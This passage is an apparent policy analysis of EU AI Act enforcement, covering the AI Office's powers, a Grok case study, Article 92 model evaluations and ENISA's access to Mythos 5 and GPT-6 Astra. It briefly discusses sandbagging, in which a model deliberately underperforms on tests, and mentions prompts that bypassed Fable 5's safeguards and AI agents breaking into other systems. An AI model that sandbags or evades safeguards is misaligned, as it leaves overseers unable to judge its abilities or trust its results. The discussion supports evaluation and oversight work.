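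Ireland, where many large platforms have their EU headquarters, wanted to wait until the EU could judge whether the shared supervision under the DSA had worked. It proposed that the AI Office act against AI on very large platforms only if the authority in the company's home country had not. Estonia wanted to limit the Office to cross-border cases. Neither proposal became law. Estonia's proposal would have changed little for the largest chatbots, which people use in every member state, but it would have left systems used more locally with national authorities.

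The Netherlands also warned that if the AI Office decided not to pursue a case, no national authority could step in, even if it suspected a breach. The final text reduces this risk by requiring the Office to answer national authorities' requests, but those authorities still cannot act in its place.

### The AI Office's powers over systems

The AI Office now has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it oversees. It can start an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and it can use its powers before opening a formal investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The right to complain under Article 85 clearly covers systems, so someone harmed by ChatGPT has a clearer route to the Office than someone who suspects a fault in the model alone.

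The Office can request information, which the company may decline to give, or demand it through a binding decision. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain how it works and preserve relevant data. Its officials can also enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The police may help if a company obstructs the officials. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the Office's decision.

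Chapter V contains no similar right to enter a model provider's offices, so the Office has stronger investigative powers here over ChatGPT than over the model behind it. The Office may use what it collects about a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those purposes include the rules for models. Evidence from inspecting a chatbot could therefore help the Office build a case about the model, although its reasons for the inspection would have to concern the chatbot. The power to enter premises has limited use against American companies that keep their technical staff and records outside the EU, though the Office can conduct remote inspections.

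The fines can also be higher. Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry the same maximum as breaches of the rules for models. The Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, and can recover the full cost of its work on a breach. Companies can offer binding commitments to end a case, and the Office must publish its decisions on commitments, breaches and fines.

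### Working with national authorities

A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems can ask the AI Office to act. The authority sends its request through the country's single contact point and must name the company, describe the facts and give reasons. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either saying that it will act or explaining why it will not. No such deadline applies when a national authority asks the Commission to act against a model provider under Article 88(2).

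Slovakia had asked that national authorities be able to raise concerns on their own initiative, and this procedure lets them. It will work poorly in countries that are slow to name their authorities, because a government without a contact point has no formal way to send a request.

The AI Office must also keep national authorities informed. It must tell the authority in the company's home country before an inspection, and send that authority a copy of any request for information. Before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a system, it must notify the authorities in the countries affected. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the Office, which passes the information to the home country.

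National authorities must give the AI Office the help it needs, and can carry out inspections on its behalf under their own law. Sweden worried that requests for help could take staff away from national work. It wanted a right to refuse them in defined circumstances, as ordinary EU product law allows, but Article 75 contains no such right.

Poland was concerned that the AI Office could obtain personal data about millions of people by examining public bodies' systems, so it proposed that the Office work with national authorities when doing so. The final text requires a national market surveillance authority to assist the Office whenever its action involves access to a public body's data or AI system. Poland also proposed a duty to coordinate with EU and national cybersecurity authorities. The final Article 75 does not contain that duty, so the AI Office could act without a cybersecurity authority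 when it investigates a chatbot that helps attackers.

### A worked example: Grok on X

The American company xAI develops the Grok models and chatbot, and belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. They created and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

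| Part of the problem | Law | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The Grok model | AI Act, Chapter V | AI Office |
| The Grok chatbot, on X or as a separate app | AI Act rules for systems | AI Office |
| An outside company's use of Grok | AI Act rules for deployers | National market surveillance authority |
| X's duty to assess and reduce risks on its platform | DSA | Commission, through its DSA staff |
| Personal data in X posts, photographs and altered images | GDPR | Data protection authorities, led by Ireland's |

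The chatbot on X falls under the AI Office because it comes from the same undertaking as the model and because X is a very large online platform. Only the first reason applies to the separate Grok app. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads oversight of personal data because X has its EU headquarters in Dublin.

The Commission opened a DSA case about Grok in January 2026, before it had enforcement powers over models under the AI Act. On 3 December, Vergnolle was still describing the investigation as a test of the DSA. The Irish authority announced an inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok in April 2025, and a second inquiry, into the sexualised images, in February 2026.

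The Commission had already fined X €120 million over transparency in late 2025, about two years after opening its first DSA case against the company, and it accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Elon Musk, who controls X, is challenging the fine, and the American government has announced that it will join him, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. A large fine over Grok could lead to a similar dispute.

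Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited systems that produce this material. The ban covers systems designed to produce it, as well as systems where such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The AI Office could use the ban against xAI if Grok still produced such images and its safeguards were inadequate. The original events predate the ban, so the Commission has to rely on the DSA for those. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should first enforce the ones it has.

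The Commission now enforces both the AI Act and the DSA, but according to the amendment's preamble, it may use information obtained under one law in an investigation under the other only if the company agrees. If X refused, the AI Office might have to ask again for documents that the Commission's DSA team already held. This protects the company's right to know why an authority wants its information, but it reduces the efficiency that justified central supervision.

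The preamble also makes a very large platform's DSA risk assessments and audits the first step in examining AI on that platform. The DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. If both laws lead to fines for the same conduct, the authorities must take the earlier fine into account so that the total is proportionate.

The amendment does not transfer any GDPR powers to the AI Office, and the Irish data protection authority can demand information directly from X. Under the revised Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain AI Act documents from a market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. The AI Office acts as the market surveillance authority for Grok, so the Irish authority could ask it for documents about the chatbot.

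### A start-up's app and a bank's loan system

When a start-up builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the app. If the app gives students false information about how it grades them, the national authority can order the start-up to correct the information. If the model is the cause, the authority has to involve the Commission.

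The start-up's supervisor could change even if the app did not. If OpenAI bought the company, the model and the app would come from the same undertaking, and the AI Office would take over supervision. The same could happen if the start-up retrained the model heavily enough to become a model provider itself. If a very large platform added the app to its service, the Office would supervise the start-up as the app's provider. The platform, as a separate company that only used the app, would remain under national supervision for its AI Act duties as a deployer. The Commission would enforce the platform's main duties under the DSA.

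Suppose a bank uses a supplier's model to build a system for assessing loan applicants. The bank and the supplier are separate undertakings, so the first part of Article 75 does not apply, and the bank's national financial supervisor is responsible for the system. The bank would need the exception for financial institutions only if it had also developed the model.

The result changes if the supplier builds the loan system itself and sells it to the bank. The supplier then provides both the model and the system and is not a financial institution, so the AI Office supervises it. The financial supervisor still oversees how the bank uses the system, so two authorities could examine the same system. Before the wording was final, Ireland had asked who would supervise credit-scoring systems of this kind, and Germany had wanted to exempt credit scoring altogether. Most of the AI Act duties that the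 two authorities would enforce begin only in December 2027.

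## The Commission's legal right to inspect a model

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to examine a model itself, for example if it doubts a provider's test results showing that the model cannot break into a computer network without human help. The article leaves most practical details to a second law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Implementing regulations are binding rules that the European Commission adopts to put an existing EU law into practice. The Commission adopted this regulation on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

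### The two grounds for an evaluation

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* sets out two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. On this second ground, it does not have to wait for an alert or request information first.

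Suppose the provider gave its model one hour for each hacking task, although customers can leave it running for days. If the Office asks for results from longer tests and the provider has none, the information is insufficient and the Office may run its own tests. If outside researchers show that the model has broken into a practice network, the Office could start investigating a systemic risk straight away.

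In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission should seek access to a model only as a last resort. The Act comes close to requiring this for compliance checks but sets no such condition for investigating systemic risks.

### From dialogue to access

The Office may begin with a structured dialogue, in which it asks the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and anything else it has done to reduce risk. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation.

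The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. Article 92 requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Under the implementing regulation, the decision must also specify the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available and the conditions for doing so. The decision can also set a minimum speed for the model's answers and a minimum number of requests that the connection must handle.

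These technical requirements matter because providers often limit how many requests a user can send. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) warns that such limits can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts on average, an evaluator who can make only 50 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. With 1,000 attempts, that chance falls below 1%.

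The provider must grant access without undue delay and within the time limit. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that providers could not contest the terms before complying, according to PPC Land (2026). The final regulation does not create a procedure for doing so. A provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the decision remains in force during the challenge unless a court suspends it. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it, but the Act's enforcement powers over model providers do not let officials enter a data centre and take a copy of the model.

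### What each kind of access can reveal

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation gives a longer list but does not define the items, so the descriptions below follow ordinary technical usage.

| Kind of access | What it usually involves | What an evaluator can learn |
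|---|---|---|
| API | Sending requests to the model from a program, as business customers do | How the model responds to large numbers of questions, tasks and attempted attacks |
| Internal access | Using tools or versions of the model that customers do not see | Whether staff have a more capable or less restricted version |
| Source code | Reading the programs that train, run and filter the model | Whether safeguards work as the provider's documents describe |
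| Model weights | Examining or copying the trained parameters | What the model can do after further training, and what happens inside it when it behaves in a certain way |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examining the computers and networks that run the model | How well the provider protects the model from theft or misuse |
| System state | Inspecting and changing the model's working data during use | Whether a particular instruction, memory or internal signal causes a behaviour |

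Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, as with an ordinary API. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data and see limited information about its internal calculations, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of those calculations and trace how each parameter affects an answer.

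Black-box tests can miss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, cites a 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model by the research organisation METR. METR warned that its test was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. According to Uuk, METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Charnock and colleagues also found that reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. Deeper access does not guarantee a clear answer, since researchers still struggle to interpret much of what happens inside a large model.

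Safeguards create a similar problem, because a model's refusal to write code for an attack shows the evaluator that the safeguard works but not whether the model could write the code without it. A criminal who bypasses the safeguard or steals the weights would get the underlying capability. Uuk therefore wanted the regulation to guarantee access to versions with and without safeguards. The final text does not mention such versions, but it forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could argue that a safeguard is such a constraint.

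CCIA Europe wanted API access to be preferred because other kinds of access could expose trade secrets. API access would be enough for many checks on how a released model behaves, but not for checking whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests or how well the provider protects its weights. The final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission should have to justify requesting weights when API access would be enough.

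### Employees' access and the power to stop logging

Under the regulation, the Commission can request "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and access is not limited to these levels. If a company's engineers can run the model without its filters, the company will find it hard to argue that giving an evaluator the same access is technically impossible.

AI & Partners complained that this standard would vary between providers. For example, the number of engineers allowed to copy the weights might range from a handful at a careful company to dozens at another. CCIA Europe said the wording went far beyond comparable EU laws and would set a dangerous precedent. Providers with strict internal controls also have reason to worry, because each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely.

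The Commission can also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that could watch the tests might adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. The provider could, for instance, train the model to refuse the specific requests used in the tests without fixing the general weakness.

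CCIA Europe objected that logs help a company detect intruders, and that Article 55 requires providers to keep systemic-risk models secure. If someone stole an evaluator's password while logging was off, the company might never find out what the thief had done. The association suggested a controlled testing environment that keeps the logs but protects their confidentiality. This looks like the better solution where it is technically possible. The regulation allows it, because the Commission may switch off only as much logging as necessary.

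### Who may examine the model

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Its AI safety unit has so few people that the Commission will probably need outside help with a demanding evaluation. Christoph warned that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

Under activeMind.legal's *Article 68*, experts must have relevant expertise, be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. To assess independence, the Commission considers whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also considers the expert's earlier evaluations for the Commission, and any contracts with the provider concerned or another over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the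 appointment.

A recent contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify an expert, because the Commission only has to take it into account. Uuk found these rules weaker than those of the European Medicines Agency, which considers employment in the pharmaceutical industry over the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, whose experts declare interests from the previous five years. He also noted that an evaluator may depend on an AI company for research funding or computing power without having a formal contract.

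But Uuk did not want to exclude people with industry experience. He proposed letting evaluators come directly from AI companies until 2 August 2028, with stricter rules after that. He also proposed banning evaluators from working for a provider for 12 months after an evaluation. The final regulation has no such ban, so an expert could assess a company's model and take a job there soon afterwards, unless their contract with the Commission prevents it.

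The Commission can select experts in three ways:

- through a call for expressions of interest, which it can use to build a standing list;
- directly from the scientific panel;
- through a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel, partly because the panel also sends the alerts that can lead to an evaluation. An expert who had voted for an alert might be reluctant to conclude that it was mistaken. The Commission could avoid this by choosing a member who had not voted for the alert, although the regulation does not require it to. The Commission could hardly have accepted the objection in full, since Article 92 allows appointments from the panel.

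Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security. Before appointing them, the Commission must assess whether they have, or can use, suitable security procedures. The provider cannot veto an expert, but it can submit reasoned observations if it believes the expert lacks the required competence or independence. For example, it could submit good evidence that the expert used to advise a competitor. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks the required competence or independence.

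### Whether ENISA or a national institute could be appointed

Article 92 and the implementing regulation neither name ENISA as a possible evaluator nor exclude it. The regulation refers to an expert's ownership, governance and staff, which suggests that organisations can qualify as well as individuals. The Commission can hire organisations through procurement. ENISA has cybersecurity expertise and is not owned by an AI company. Its ties to the Commission would not disqualify it, because the independence test concerns ties to providers.

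ENISA also has voluntary access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission would have to consider whether the terms of that access made ENISA dependent on either company. ENISA would also need authority under its founding law to do the work, and staff with the right skills. If it met these conditions, it could examine a model on the Commission's behalf, with a legal right of access it does not have on its own.

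A national AI institute could qualify in the same way. Many institutes test models under agreements with the companies that develop them, which gives them experience but also creates a relationship that the Commission has to assess. The EU's planned evaluation capacity could eventually make the Commission less dependent on outside testers.

### Interim measures before a case opens

An evaluation can take months, and a dangerous model could do harm in the meantime. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to order urgent measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence points to an infringement. The Commission could, for example, stop a provider from making a model available in the EU.

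CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power, arguing that the AI Act allows such measures only against AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers the Act gives the Commission. It also pointed out that the draft did not give providers a chance to respond before an order took effect, and that removing a model could disrupt many applications built on it.

This legal objection is credible because the Commission based the regulation on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which concern the arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and Article 92(6) does not mention interim measures. In the Commission's favour, Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU courts would have to decide whether that is enough to support Article 5(3). Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a measure under Article 93 but does not mention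 interim measures, so it is unclear how the Commission would punish a provider that disobeyed one.

Uuk strongly supported the power, because a faulty model can quickly harm many businesses and users. He wanted the Commission to confirm that it covered models already on the market, and to also allow interim measures after proceedings open. Neither change appears in the final text. Read literally, Article 5(3) no longer applies once proceedings begin, even though the investigation may be far from finished. The Commission would then have to rely on Article 93.

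### How a provider can defend itself

If the Commission is considering a fine, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply and can ask for more time before the deadline. Its reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider can also see the Commission's file once it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document that the findings mention, with confidential information redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts engaged by the provider can normally read the unredacted file but cannot share its confidential contents with the provider. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents from these advisers too. It does not disclose its internal documents or those of the AI Board and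 the scientific panel.

CCIA Europe feared that these rules could expose source code and trade secrets. The provider already knows its own secrets, so the danger is mainly to other companies, such as a competitor that might have given the Commission technical information for comparison. If the Commission wants to disclose information its owner considers confidential, the owner has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

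The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the date of the infringement or, if it was continuous, from the date it ended. The five years start again if the Commission requests information, requests access to the model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. If a provider stopped breaking the rules on 1 March 2027, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. A request for information on 1 March 2030 would move the deadline to 1 March 2035. Further requests could extend it to 1 March 2037 at the latest, not counting any time the case spent in court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

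### What changed between the draft and the final text

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Its response to critics can be seen mainly in the changes it made to the text.

| Issue | March draft | Final text | What critics wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
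| Access to the model | A broad list, including employees' access | A similar list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives | AI & Partners: only necessary and proportionate access |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it | CCIA Europe: no such power |
| Objecting to an expert | No formal procedure | Provider may submit reasoned observations | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object |
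| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required | Uuk: public declarations covering three years |
| Time to answer findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By a decision, for reasons such as misleading information or a change in risk | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence |
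| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | Available before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete them; Uuk: extend them |

The changes favour industry more often than civil society, but most are modest. The Commission kept every major kind of access from the draft, and the concession on reopening cases is small because the list of reasons is not exhaustive. It also kept the 50-page limit, which CCIA Europe had wanted it to waive in complex cases. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, had emphasised proportionality, confidentiality and due process.

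The regulation omits several of Uuk's other proposals. He wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, so that Parliament, journalists and researchers could judge how well it was supervising providers. He also asked for evaluations long enough to suit the model's complexity and for explicit protection of complainants' identities.

Uuk also pointed to a gap in the penalty rules. The regulation sets time limits for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies, but neither it nor Article 101 specifies when the Commission can impose them on a model provider or how large they can be. A provider that refuses access to its model might therefore face a single fine and little further pressure to grant it.

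### Use of the power so far

The Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. It has no duty to announce one, so a confidential evaluation is possible. Its known enforcement work has consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their duties under Article 55. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission will have grounds to evaluate the models concerned.

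In October the Commission also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A spokesperson said in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that the Office should focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models. Several AI Office officials and independent experts argued in a joint article that evaluations should produce meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers, according to MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in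 joint article*.

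## How ENISA obtained access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 ENISA was testing two models with strong hacking abilities that their developers had provided voluntarily. OpenAI gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of releasing it. Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April and offered ENISA access around 1 June, but the Commission could not confirm working access until 10 September.

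### The restricted release and the first requests

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this kind, as better than most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. By early June, the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing instead of putting Mythos on general sale. The project let more than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google, use the model for defensive purposes only, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. It aimed to secure critical software before similar abilities became widely available. Most of the first partners were American, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

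Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was an early exception. It tested Mythos Preview on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve hidden text, and on longer simulated attacks with several stages. The model completed expert-level tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

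The EU asked for access from April onwards without success. On 6 May the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic declined to attend, saying the invitation had come at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her staff had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. That month, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

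Some people at the hearing did not consider the lack of access an emergency. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already fixing their own software with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, said the discussion concerned a whole class of new models and that Europe should not neglect basic security while it waited for them.

### The offer around 1 June

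Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

An ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access to the model, and the EU first had to set up suitable security arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quoted an ENISA source who said the access "has not yet been confirmed".

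The two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, heise online reported, citing the *Financial Times*. This problem arises with any model that runs on its developer's computers. To find flaws in a government network, the model needs the network's code or a connection to it, so the developer could learn about weaknesses that the government wants to keep secret.

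The offer was for Mythos Preview. Its successor, Mythos 5, was not yet out when Anthropic made the offer, although some later articles say that the company promised ENISA Mythos 5 three months before delivering it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes it as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests.

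### The American order of 12 June

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national, including foreigners living in the United States. The order also covered Fable 5, a more heavily safeguarded model that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

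The department acted after researchers showed that carefully worded prompts could get past Fable 5's safeguards and might make it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the researchers' demonstration, which weakens the case for restricting only these two models. The government did not publish the order, so outsiders cannot judge its full reasoning. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

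The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the suspension a "kill switch", meaning that a foreign government could remotely cut Europe off from a service it relied on. As a precedent, the council cited Adobe's 2019 decision to suspend its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. The comparison fits the purpose of the order behind the models' suspension, which was aimed at foreign users, but American users lost access to the models as well.

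The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Accounts differ on who could then use Mythos 5. The German Marshall Fund says that approved American government bodies and Glasswing participants regained access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* says that only approved American organisations did. If Techzine is right, ENISA still could not use Mythos 5 at that point, despite its place in Glasswing.

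### Whether ENISA already had access in July

*Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 7 July 2026) reported that ENISA and other European authorities had gained restricted access to Mythos through Glasswing. On 17 June, five days after Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, CEPS had also listed ENISA among the organisations with access.

These reports probably treated the offer of a place in Glasswing as access to the model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier and that the two sides had since negotiated how much ENISA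 could use the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), a September report also by Bertuzzi, dates the access to that month.

The American order accounts for only part of the delay, as it was in force for 18 of the 101 days between the reported offer on 1 June and the confirmation on 10 September. ENISA and Anthropic kept talking during that time and met on 18 June, according to Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*. The rest of the delay could have come from Europe's security preparations, the negotiations over scope or continued American limits on Mythos 5. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said how much each contributed.

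### OpenAI's quicker grants

OpenAI approached the EU while Anthropic was still refusing access. In May, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission offering a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. He said the company had also begun contacting member states. According to LaCasse, Anthropic's competitors were using such offers to try to position themselves as alternatives.

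ENISA then received a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and later GPT-6 Astra, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it by 10 September.

| | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 June 2026, to selected partners | 3 September 2026 |
| Commission confirms ENISA's access | 10 September 2026 | 10 September 2026 |
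| Time from release to confirmation | About three months | About a week |
| Earlier model from the same company at ENISA | None confirmed | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Limits made public | Defensive use only; no access to Mythos 5.1 | None |

The comparison may make Anthropic look slower than it would have been in the same circumstances, because OpenAI already had an arrangement with ENISA when Astra came out and the order of 12 June did not apply to OpenAI's models. But Anthropic also started later, making its offer at the end of May after weeks of European requests, while OpenAI had made its offer in the second week of that month.

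### Known terms and newer models

Techzine reported that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. The agency can therefore look for flaws in European software or test whether the model helps security staff respond to an attack, but it cannot use the model to break into someone else's systems. ENISA does not have access to Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards. Anthropic did not give that version to Britain's AI Security Institute either, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

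Most of the other terms remain secret. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency is testing. This makes any future results harder to interpret, since extra filters could hide what the model can do. In confirming the access, Regnier also did not say how many people can use the model, how long the access lasts or whether Anthropic can see what they do with it. The terms for GPT-6 Astra are even less clear.

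Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. By early December, neither the companies nor the Commission had announced that ENISA could use either model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. The model completed the institute's hardest simulated attack in all 12 attempts (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unless the companies have extended ENISA's access without announcing it, the agency is working with models that are out of date.

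### Why companies restrict access and why governments want it

Anthropic repeatedly said it limited access because of the risk of misuse. A model that finds thousands of unknown flaws is as useful to a criminal as to a defender, and each new user adds a password that someone could steal. Limiting access also gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get a similar tool. This works only if the developer can trust the security of every organisation it admits, and ENISA was still arranging secure access in June.

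Companies also have a legal reason to be cautious. According to Bertuzzi, OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to let the British institute test their models because it has no regulatory power. Test results in Brussels could be used in an enforcement case. ENISA cannot impose fines, so the companies may have found it easier to work with than the AI Office, although it works closely with the Commission.

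The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* (2026) warns that developers dealing with many governments could face several inconsistent access and evaluation processes, which could delay useful tools for defenders.

European governments need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. ENISA (2026) warned that attackers could have a working exploit for a flaw before the software's maker releases a fix, and said that small companies might need help getting the latest models. An authority without access to a model has to rely on the developer's description of the danger or on another country's tests. The European Commission accepted in its July plan that safety could justify restricting access, though it objected to undisclosed criteria.

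CEPS also complained that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to test AI models' hacking abilities itself.

The harm from the delay is hard to measure. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, so Europe's defenders could have learned much of what they needed from other models. But ENISA could not have known whether the same was true of Mythos 5 without trying it. Europe also has a case for access even if no single model is uniquely dangerous, because if several companies have such models, the EU needs a reliable way to get access to each new one. Months of negotiation over Mythos did not produce a reliable process, and the Commission's planned blueprint for access is an attempt to create one.

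### What the Cybersecurity Act lets ENISA do

Under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, ENISA's task is to help achieve a high common level of cybersecurity across the EU. Article 9 requires it to analyse emerging technologies and assess their effects on cybersecurity, which gives it a good legal basis for testing Mythos 5.

ENISA has no right to access the technology it is supposed to analyse. An EU agency has only the powers that legislators give it, and the Act does not require companies to let ENISA examine their products. ENISA can ask for a model, but the company can legally refuse. If the Commission appointed ENISA as an expert under Article 92, the agency would be using the Commission's right of access, not its own.

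The agency also has to fit such work into its existing plans. Its management board sets priorities in a multi-year programme. According to ENISA's *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025), the board was due to adopt the current programme by 30 November 2025, more than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

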